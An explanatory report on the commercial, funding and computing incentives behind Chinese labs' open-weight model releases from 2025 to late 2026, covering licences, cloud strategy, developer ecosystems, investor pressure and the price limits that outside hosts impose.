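# Commercial and computing incentives behind Chinese labs' open-weight releases

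## Which Chinese labs release their model weights?

Since the start of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, all leading Chinese AI developers, have published their most capable language models online for anyone to download and run. Most leading US developers keep their best models on computers they control and sell access, although Meta is a partial exception. The Chinese practice needs some explaining as a business decision, because training such a model takes many expensive chips, and once a lab publishes the model, a competitor can download it and sell access without having paid for any of the training.

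### What "open" means

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The largest Chinese models now have more than two trillion parameters. Most of these models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small share of the parameters is used to process any one piece of text, so developers often give both the total number of parameters and the number that are active.

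An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, under whatever licence. A closed model is one that people can use only through services its developer controls. A fully open-source developer usually discloses the training data, the complete source code and the training process as well as the weights (Lv, 2026, *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*). Few developers anywhere go that far, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an essay published by The Strategist in late July 2026, says that Chinese has one loose term for both open-weight and open-source, so a Chinese company that promises to "open-source" a model normally means that it will publish the weights.

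Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every request uses chips. Labs sell inference mainly through an API, a paid connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. They charge by the token, a piece of text about a word long or less. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its newest model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If a model is open-weight, third-party hosts can also run it on their own chips and charge for access. This matters most for the largest models, because customers without powerful computers can download the weights but can do little with them, so they must still buy inference.

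A model's licence determines what a company hosting it owes the lab. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow commercial use, including hosting, without payment. Other licences are free for most users but require companies with revenue above a set level to reach a separate agreement with the lab.

### The labs and their businesses

The developers earn their money in different ways, so a free download does not cost each of them the same.

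Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, renting out computers and software to other businesses. A customer who downloads one of its Qwen models for free may still rent Alibaba's machines to run it. The company also has the resources to publish models in many sizes. Its 2025 Qwen3 family included eight language models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

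DeepSeek is closer to a research laboratory. It sells API access but has no cloud business of its own. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and was funded by it. In October 2026, however, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from outside investors, with Tencent backing the round, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

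Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are start-ups that depend on revenue from their models and money from investors. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, a spin-out from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM series. The backers of both include Alibaba and Tencent, which are much larger companies, and Zhipu also has state investors. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues put Moonshot's value at about $4 billion and Zhipu's at about $5.6 billion, compared with roughly $380 billion for Alibaba. Zhipu and MiniMax announced plans to list on the stock market shortly after publishing their strongest open models at the end of 2025, according to *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open-weight models.

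ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which are large consumer businesses, have released model weights more selectively. ByteDance's Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. The company publishes some tools and models, including one for writing code, but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed. Tencent was among the first big companies to put DeepSeek's R1 into its own consumer products. From May 2025 it published more of its own work, mostly in vision, video and 3D. But in April 2026 it still sold its flagship Hunyuan language models only through its cloud, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*.

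Baidu changed course most visibly. Its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of proprietary models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 series. Meinhardt and colleagues call this a U-turn and attribute it partly to competitive pressure from other labs' open releases. As of April 2026, however, Baidu's next generation, ERNIE 5.0, was closed, while older generations remained open.

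More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models. Besides these eight, they include the delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi.

### Releases from January 2025 to December 2026

Chinese labs published weights before 2025, but often under more restrictive licences. Alibaba restricted the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to research use, and DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for V3 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step, under the MIT licence. The release alarmed investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any US company had before.

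Other labs followed within months. Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April under Apache 2.0, Baidu released Ernie 4.5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July under a modified MIT licence that requires attribution from very large commercial users. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July under the standard MIT licence, and MiniMax released M2 later in the year. By 4 December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best US open model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' comparisons of their answers. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report the figure, warn that labs can game such rankings, though a lead of 22 models is hard to attribute to gaming alone.

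Even in 2025, Alibaba did not release the weights of all its models. In September it launched its first trillion-parameter model and kept the weights closed, as Hwang notes in an article for the Korean outlet DigitalToday summarizing *South China Morning Post* reporting. That same month it released the weights of Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles text, images, audio and video.

In spring 2026, some labs shifted toward closed models. Within one week Alibaba launched three, including Qwen3.6-Plus, which is aimed at coding, and Qwen3.5-Omni, whose predecessor was open. Zhipu announced the closed GLM-5-Turbo at about the same time. Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.7, was also closed. By late July, The Strategist counted Alibaba as the only company to have stepped back from releasing its flagships' weights, a count that leaves out GLM-5-Turbo.

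The largest releases came soon afterwards. On 19 July Alibaba said that Qwen3.8 would be open. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, along with a technical report and some of its training software. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the world's largest open-weight model at the time. It ranked third on the tests of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot said developers could freely download, run and adapt K3 for internal research or for products they sell to end users.

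MiniMax released the weights of H3, a video generator, on 3 August, although ByteDance and Kuaishou had kept their leading video models closed. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that Alibaba began selling Qwen3.8-Max by API on the same day and promised the weights for the following week. The weights arrived on 13 August, the same day DeepSeek launched the official version of its open V4 Pro. DeepSeek routinely releases its weights, but according to Lv, Alibaba had never before released the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier.

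The labs reached this point by opening new models, not by going back and releasing the ones they had withheld in spring. Lv's survey of the summer's open models includes Qwen3.8-Max and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but none of the three models that had caused the stir in April. The difference hardly matters to a customer who wants the best available weights. It does matter for judging the labs' intentions, because a lab can open a successor without regretting its decision to withhold the earlier model.

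Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot and Alibaba had both sold a new flagship for a week or two before anyone else could host it. Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

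Alibaba then closed its top tier again. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with the open flagships of earlier Qwen generations. The contrast holds for Qwen3, but within the Max tier the open release in August was the exception. Alibaba promised smaller versions, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported, and had released the first by 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) gives its size as 35 billion parameters, about one-seventieth of the flagship's, and its licence as Apache 2.0.

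MiniMax launched its flagship M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December, at first only through its paid services. The company has said that it will publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TrustList's directory entry *MiniMax M4*. No weights or licence had appeared when TrustList compiled the entry. MiniMax had also presented its previous flagship, M3, as a model that would become open.

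On the same day, DeepSeek set out conditions for future releases. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the company restated its commitment to open weights but will now approve a model's online service and its downloadable weights separately. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes the conditions. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks. If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model in every area, DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety tests. If it equals or beats the best open-weight model in any area, an internal ethics committee must approve the release. A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models also needs a documented margin of safety.

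The table is current as of early December 2026. Where a flagship is closed or its licence is not yet known, the last column gives the terms of another model from the same lab for comparison, if there is one.

| Lab | Main business | Latest flagship | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud computing | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed; smaller Qwen4 model open | Apache 2.0 (smaller model) |
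| DeepSeek | Research lab selling API access | V4 Pro (August 2026) | Open | MIT for most releases |
| Moonshot | Model sales | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open since November | Free for internal research and end-user products (Kimi K3) |
| Zhipu | Model sales | GLM-5.2 (as of August 2026) | Open | MIT (GLM-4.5, 2025) |
| MiniMax | Model sales | M4 (December 2026) | Promised | None published yet |
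| ByteDance | Consumer apps | Seedance 2.5, for video (July 2026) | Flagship video line closed | – |
| Tencent | Consumer apps and games | Hunyuan 4 (November 2026) | Earlier flagships closed as of April | – |
| Baidu | Search | ERNIE 5.0 (as of April 2026) | Closed; Ernie 4.5 open | – |

A few months of such releases are weak evidence of what these labs will do next, and forecasts based on them have not lasted long. In February 2026 Hugging Face's staff expected openness to remain the dominant approach among Chinese developers for the near future, but about two months later Alibaba and Zhipu were launching closed models. In April ChinaTalk's writers predicted that the leading labs would close because they needed revenue, leaving open releases mostly to labs somewhat behind the Chinese frontier. They thought even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not stop the others from closing. Within four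 months Moonshot had published an open model that ranked third in the world, and Alibaba had released the weights of a model tier it had always kept closed. Qwen4-Max fits ChinaTalk's forecast better, but it is one launch by one company, in the same month that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro openly.

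## What does a lab gain by giving its weights away?

Executives have been fairly open about what their labs expect to gain by giving weights away. Alibaba's leaders point to cloud sales and foreign customers, while the founders of Moonshot and DeepSeek have spoken more about outside developers and their own staff.

### Cheap models, paid computing

In November 2025 an interviewer at the University of Hong Kong asked Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, how the company made money "by being so generous". Tsai replied, "We don't make money from AI," meaning the models themselves. The exchange appears in *China's AI firms scaled up on open-source models*, an April 2026 article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Tsai compared using a model on Alibaba's cloud to staying in a hotel, where guests rent a room instead of building one and pay for extras such as room service.

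Models and the computers that run them are what economists call complements, meaning that people use them together and a price cut for one raises demand for the other. In 2002 the software engineer Joel Spolsky described a strategy of "commoditising your complement", in which a company makes the complement cheap or free and profits from its own product. Google did this with Android, a free phone operating system that helped entrench its search engine. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming in Chinese), said in September 2025 that Qwen should become "the Android system of the AI era", according to GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025). In the same speech, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* summarises, Wu called large models the next operating system and the AI cloud the next computer, so Alibaba would give away its models and charge for cloud computing.

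In June 2025, Tsai had said he expected open models to increase demand for AI, and with it the need for training and later for inference. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a survey of possible motives written for the Indian think tank Takshashila, quotes the remark. His expectation depends on most customers not wanting to run models themselves. That seems a safe assumption because, as Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) points out, self-hosting takes security, monitoring and maintenance as well as powerful computers.

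Alibaba's results are at least consistent with the theory. Its cloud revenue grew 34 per cent year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and the AI-related part at least doubled. The research firm Omdia estimates that Alibaba has about 36 per cent of the Chinese cloud market. CRN Asia's *From commodity to currency* calculates annualised cloud revenue of about $24.8 billion and reports that the company aims for $100 billion from cloud and AI together within five years.

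It is harder to say how much of the growth came from open weights. Kotasthane and colleagues credit a significant part of it to developers building on free Qwen models, but growth rates don't show whether a customer came for Qwen or rented Alibaba's machines to run DeepSeek's R1. Customers who came to run R1 also pose a problem for the theory, because if any free model brings in cloud business, Alibaba could save the cost of training and let other labs supply the models. One reason for Alibaba to train its own is that it can then design its models and machines to work together. Hugging Face describes Alibaba as combining its models, chips, platforms and applications in a single engineering stack.

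Profits support the theory less well than revenue does. The South China Morning Post reports single-digit margins for Alibaba's cloud, against about 40 to 50 per cent for OpenAI and Anthropic, and attributes the US companies' pricing power to their exclusive control over inference. The comparison is rough, since a cloud company also rents out storage and ordinary servers, but it points to a weakness in the theory. Giving away models raises a company's profits on cloud services only if competitors cannot sell those services just as cheaply, and Alibaba competes with Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance in the Chinese cloud market. When several labs publish models of similar quality, any of these clouds can offer them, and customers can choose on price. Zhang Jiang, a consultant to AI start-ups, told the newspaper that competition from both Chinese and US models pushes prices down.

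Daniel Yue, who studies open-source business strategies at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sees less conflict between openness and profit. He argues that a model is only one layer of what a company sells, and that most AI companies keep some layers open and others closed. On this view, Alibaba can profit while releasing open models, but it must keep something that others cannot copy. Taipei Times (2026) suggested in April that closing the most advanced models and charging for them was one way to escape the industry's price war.

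Alibaba's actions since then suggest that extra cloud demand does not cover the cost of its largest models. Until the summer, it let companies run its open models on their own machines for free. For Qwen3.8, it planned to ask major commercial users of the weights for a share of their revenue, according to Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open-weight models*. Three months later, it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max.

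The complement argument is weaker still for a start-up. If a free Kimi model leads a company to rent machines from Alibaba, Alibaba collects the rent and Moonshot gets nothing. Tsai said in Dubai in February 2026 that "pure-play" model developers struggle to earn money from open models, while "full-stack" companies can earn it elsewhere in the chain, from cloud computing to applications. The account in Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) is favourable to Alibaba, which sells the full stack, but the reasoning holds. Alibaba can even gain twice from an open model by Moonshot or Zhipu, as a shareholder in the start-up and as a host of the model.

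### Outside developers

Start-ups instead use openness to build a developer community quickly, the analyst Poe Zhao told Egypt Independent. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, came round to this view slowly. In March 2024, before Moonshot had published the weights of any Kimi model, he said it would very likely be irrational for a lab with the leading model to open it, though laggards might do so "to stir things up". By August 2025 Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as a mixture of belief and competitive strategy. He said openness did not improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers. A legal start-up, for instance, could train a specialised agent on top of K2.

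A year later Harvey, a US legal technology company, likewise built its Tenet model on K2's successor, Kimi K3. Harvey had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Harvey said Tenet beat both K3 and the leading US models on complex legal tasks.

Outsiders also do engineering work that a lab would otherwise have to pay for. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026) reports that around January 2026, months before V4 came out, DeepSeek gave a small version of the model to the communities that maintain open-source AI software so that they could adapt their programs to it. Labs also learn from one another's releases. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, compares the labs to a study group, and adds that Chinese companies share because they "cannot win on a closed-source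 basis". Shared learning is a better explanation of how openness helps Chinese labs as a group than of why any one lab decides to publish, because a lab can learn from its rivals' weights without releasing its own.

The usual measure of an ecosystem is the number of derivative models, which outsiders make by training an existing model further on their own data or otherwise modifying it. By Hugging Face's count, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen by mid-2025. More than 200,000 model pages on the site carried a Qwen tag, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Kotasthane and colleagues report over 200,000 derivatives, but in Hugging Face's figures that is the number of tagged pages.

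Downloads are more numerous but an even poorer guide to revenue. AI Central reports that Qwen had passed one billion by January 2026, while the South China Morning Post still put the total at nearly one billion in April. In Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, which Lv cites, Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads worldwide, more than US models for the first time. But nobody pays for a download, and one team may download the same model many times, or download it once and use it to serve thousands of customers. Much of Qwen's use is in the developing world, among people with little money to spend on AI, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025).

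The counts are also skewed towards small models. DeepSeek has more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation but far fewer derivatives than Qwen, probably because few developers have enough computing power to retrain a model as large as DeepSeek's. Hwang notes that Qwen's growth came largely from models with a few billion parameters. Alibaba can therefore keep much of its developer following while withholding its flagship model's weights.

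Alibaba appears to use download figures when it decides what to release. When it withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba Cloud said the Omni models were less popular among developers, citing Hugging Face downloads. Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, added that building the best possible flagship always came first and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly urgent.

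Developers would become a dependable source of income only if switching were expensive. Switching would mean rewriting their applications, retraining the models they had adapted and moving to other machines. Kotasthane and colleagues think these costs are not yet high enough to keep customers if the free models disappeared. Open weights keep these costs low because a developer can move a Qwen derivative from Alibaba's cloud to a competitor's.

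### Buyers abroad

At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, Alibaba chairman Tsai urged European companies to depend less on US technology. Tsai argued that open models such as Qwen would let them diversify their suppliers and protect their data, according to Caixin's *In AI Pitch, Alibaba Chairman Urges Europe to Look Beyond U.S. Tech* (2026). A Chinese company could hardly make the data-protection argument for a closed model, but with open weights, a business that would never send confidential documents to a Chinese server can run the model on its own machines or pay a host in its own country.

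Weights that a customer has already downloaded also keep working if the supplier cuts off access. In 2026 the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, which gave foreign buyers a clear reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. The Strategist notes that Zhipu released a large open model one day after the cut-off. The timing may have been a coincidence.

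Use of Chinese open models abroad has grown fast where switching between models is easy. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In its study of 100 trillion tokens, the share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in late 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues cite this as a share of global use, but it covers only traffic through OpenRouter. By July 2026 the marketplace's five most used models by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu.

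US companies have moved more slowly. Nolan cites data from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers pay for AI. In July 2026, 6.1 per cent of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Some of those businesses presumably used open models from other countries. Ramp found that 43.5 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7 per cent paid OpenAI, and both were still growing. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found no sign that open models had reduced spending on either company.

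Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to build a model for document review, which it had previously used Anthropic's Claude for. Cursor, a popular US coding tool, has reportedly used versions of Moonshot's Kimi, and most of its users would never notice, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. That is a drawback for Moonshot if it hopes adoption will make its name known.

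Much of this demand is for cheap models, whether or not the weights are open. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that the use of open models had surged because flagships were "too expensive". Companies in India have also been switching to Chinese models to save money. A closed Chinese model at the same price could win some of these customers. Open weights matter most to buyers who object to using a Chinese API, and neither the OpenRouter ranking nor Ramp's data shows how many such buyers there are.

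Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors on a call in spring 2026 that the company no longer needed to rely on open source to raise its recognition overseas. According to Hwang's report, customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually moving to the API instead. However, Zhang was speaking to shareholders who wanted revenue, and many of those customers may have been Chinese, with no reason to distrust a Chinese supplier.

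But the point about recognition is plausible, because a lab needs to become known only once. An unusual case in August supports this. Developers gave enthusiastic reviews to an anonymous model called Ox Alpha before Zhipu confirmed that it had built it, so their praise did not depend on Zhipu's name or its record of open releases. Zhipu nevertheless kept publishing weights after Zhang's remark, including those of GLM-5.2, so recognition was probably not its only reason.

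### Recruitment and morale

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has put more emphasis on the company's own staff. In July 2024, half a year before R1, the Chinese publication Waves, part of the technology outlet 36Kr, asked him how DeepSeek could keep an advantage if it published its innovations. He replied that secrecy protects a company only for a while and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learns by doing the work. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their ideas. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang calls open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and says that DeepSeek will not become closed.

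Translations differ on whether Liang also said that openness brings in recruits. In ChinaTalk's version, he mentions only "a cultural attraction" for a company, while in Fortune's (2025) he says "it attracts talent". Later in the interview, Waves asked how DeepSeek would remain the first choice of AI researchers when it did so little to publicise itself. Liang answered that the best people want to work on the hardest problems, and did not mention openness.

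Liang returned to the subject in a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, according to a leaked transcript. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but Li and Wen (2026) write in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed its content to their newspaper, National Business Daily. An editor's note in Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) warns that individual words may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it.

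According to the transcript, Liang told investors that DeepSeek runs on a shared vision instead of performance targets, and that this vision requires openness. He said that without it the company could not hold its people together. As an example, he described how DeepSeek first set a high price for a model because it feared too much demand, and the team was unhappy. When it cut the price to a quarter, employees cheered in the company's group chat. Liang treated both low prices and open weights as forms of restraint that make staff proud of their work.

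Liang also gave a commercial reason for openness. Liang argued that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, and that a company that tried to keep all of that for itself would meet so much resistance that it would fail. Openness therefore made success more likely, and Liang claimed that it did not reduce revenue at DeepSeek's prices. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says, "At bottom we are a company", and adds that it has to think about staying alive.

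Liang said that Zhipu's openness, by contrast, felt forced, as if it were not what the company really wanted. Liang was a competitor raising money at the time, but Zhang's comments to Zhipu's shareholders that spring give the remark some support.

Accounts of the meeting differ on how firmly Liang committed DeepSeek to openness. Huxiu's summary says the company will open even its strongest future models, whereas Reuters, relying on the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports only that it is likely to. Under DeepSeek's December policy, its ethics committee must now approve the release of such a model.

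There is little independent evidence that openness helps a lab hire or keep people. The best concerns Moonshot, whose technicians told The Strategist's writer in May 2026 that the research team favoured open releases because of what they could build that way. The marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. At Alibaba, Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, a fervent advocate of open source, left shortly before the company launched its closed models in spring. His departure prompted speculation about a change of strategy, but the timing does not show that one caused the other.

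It is hard to tell from DeepSeek's record how much openness helps a lab attract and keep researchers, because the company offers them much else. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that they rarely work overtime and can spend about half their time on projects they choose. LabIndex reports that several people had left by early 2026, though most stayed. Employees were also asking what their shares and options were worth while MiniMax and Zhipu were going public at rising prices. Liang told investors that keeping the team together was the one interest DeepSeek would not compromise on, and that the recent fundraising had greatly reduced the risk of losing people. That suggests money mattered too, even to staff who believed in openness. Liang also expected the industry's shortage of AI talent to be brief, since earlier talent shortages had ended within two or three years. If he is right,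 any recruiting advantage from openness will matter less as researchers become easier to find.

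## How can a lab earn money from a model that others may host?

Chinese labs earn much less from their models than the leading US developers. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report, compares the two groups by annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve). Seven Chinese developers together had about $10.7 billion, a tenth of the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Among the Chinese labs, it lists ByteDance at about $4 billion, Alibaba at $2.4 billion, Zhipu at $1.8 billion, Moonshot at $1 billion, MiniMax at $800 million and DeepSeek at $500 million.

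These figures come from months of very fast growth, so they are well above what the labs have earned over any full year. Zhipu's revenue for all of 2025 was 724 million yuan, or about $106 million according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million only in March 2026 and $300 million in mid-June, according to TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026). In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) and lost 715 million yuan, as 黄 (2026) reports in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, citing The Information.

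Gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, are also thin. Rhodium estimates them at about 26 per cent for Zhipu and 18 per cent for MiniMax in the first half of 2026, against 45 per cent for DeepSeek in July and 65 per cent for Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's margin was only 4.7 per cent on its consumer apps but 69.4 per cent on sales to developers and businesses. Outside hosts therefore competed most directly with the higher-margin part of its business.

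### Funding and investors

In April 2026, ChinaTalk predicted that the leading Chinese labs would close their models because they were short of money. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu but about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state was spending heavily on chips but had only begun to support labs. ChinaTalk said small open models could help a company enter foreign markets but would never pay for the enormous data centres that frontier training needs.

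The funding shortage eased within months. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan, including proceeds from stock market listings. DeepSeek closed its first outside round, of roughly 50 billion yuan, in June. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in 20 billion of that himself. By October a second round had reportedly reached 100 billion yuan (孔, 2026, *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*).

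A shortage of funds also does not explain which labs kept models closed. Alibaba has far more money than any of the start-ups, yet it withheld more flagship models than they did. Zhipu had already listed its shares when it launched the closed GLM-5-Turbo. The returns investors expect seem to matter at least as much as the amount they provide. Even the large companies now have reason to want a return, because the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

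DeepSeek's investors have unusually little say. Most first-round investors hold their stakes through partnerships that Liang controls, have no votes and cannot sell for five years. They therefore cannot vote against open-weight releases or sell their stakes in that period if they dislike them. DeepSeek needs patient investors because it spent about 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, some 23 times its revenue. Its reported loss is much smaller than this spending, presumably because accounting rules spread the cost of purchased chips over several years.

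A stock market listing would bring in shareholders who can sell whenever they like. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), and reportedly plans to file by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. 黄 expects public investors to judge DeepSeek more on how well it runs its business than on a single technical breakthrough. They would also start from a high price, since Rhodium's comparison put DeepSeek's valuation at 163 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic's at 21 times. Liang could keep voting control after a listing, but he would not control the share price. Zhipu's shares fell 40 per cent in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

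### How outside hosts limit the price

Liang claimed that open weights cost DeepSeek no revenue as long as it did not charge too much. Suppose it costs the lab *c* to process a million tokens, and an outside host *k* times as much, or *kc*. With the weights open, the host can profit at any price above *kc*. If customers care only about price, the lab cannot charge much more than *kc* without losing them.

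According to Li and Wen, Liang said DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of new machines in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. The two figures match if the machines run for about five years, ignoring electricity and other costs. He supposed that a host's costs might be twenty times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek could then safely charge about six times its own cost, because no host could match that price without losing money. If DeepSeek charged 100 times its cost, a host could charge half as much and still make a large profit. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek, in its own analysis from February 2025, calculated a 545 per cent profit on R1's API. This implies a price about 6.5 times cost, which gives some support for the sixfold figure.

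By this reasoning, a lab that opens a model gives up the difference between *kc* and the price it could charge if nobody else could host the model. Liang told investors that doubling DeepSeek's prices would hardly reduce use, so the company was already charging less than it could. The limit on price would matter much more to a lab trying to earn as much as possible from each token.

DeepSeek moved closer to that limit on 13 August, when it raised V4 Pro's peak-hour price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Suppose the old price was six times cost, so that *c* was 1 yuan, and that costs did not change. DeepSeek's margin per million tokens then rose from 5 yuan to 26. But the new price of 27*c* is above Liang's limit of 20*c*, and a host with costs of 20 yuan could undercut DeepSeek by up to 7. If the old price was only three times cost, the new price is 13.5*c*, which is below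 the limit. The higher price also applies only at peak hours, while a host has to pay for its machines all day. Still, Huxiu notes that the increase left outside hosts more room for profit.

The figure of twenty is the weakest part of the argument. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. The hosts Together AI and Modal charge about the same, and DigitalOcean slightly less, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Assuming hosts cover their costs at those prices, *k* could be twenty only if Moonshot charged at least twenty times its own costs, a gross margin of at least 95 per cent. All the margins in Rhodium's comparison are far lower. At Anthropic's 65 per cent, Moonshot's price would be about 2.9 times its costs, and *k* could be no higher than that. Some hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers, and Moonshot helps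 its partners run the model. 腾讯科技 finds the similarity of the prices striking, but there is no evidence that Moonshot sets them.

Size keeps many companies from hosting a model. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which must fit in the memory of many connected chips before the model can answer any requests. Those chips cost the same however many customers use them, so a host needs heavy traffic to compete on price. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) cites analysts who think most companies would struggle to run K3 themselves. Yet more than ten outside providers offered it within about a month, so K3's size does more to keep Moonshot's customers from hosting the model themselves than to keep specialised hosts from competing with Moonshot.

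A lab can lose its lead in hosting its own model almost at once if the model is easier to run. Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August and published the weights the same day. The research group Epoch AI tracked what followed, as 张 describes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Twelve other hosts were offering the model a day later, and 26 were by 15 September, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. Zhipu's share of the model's tokens fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17 per cent, but Zhipu's daily volume fell by 70 per cent. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so Zhipu's direct customers probably switched less.

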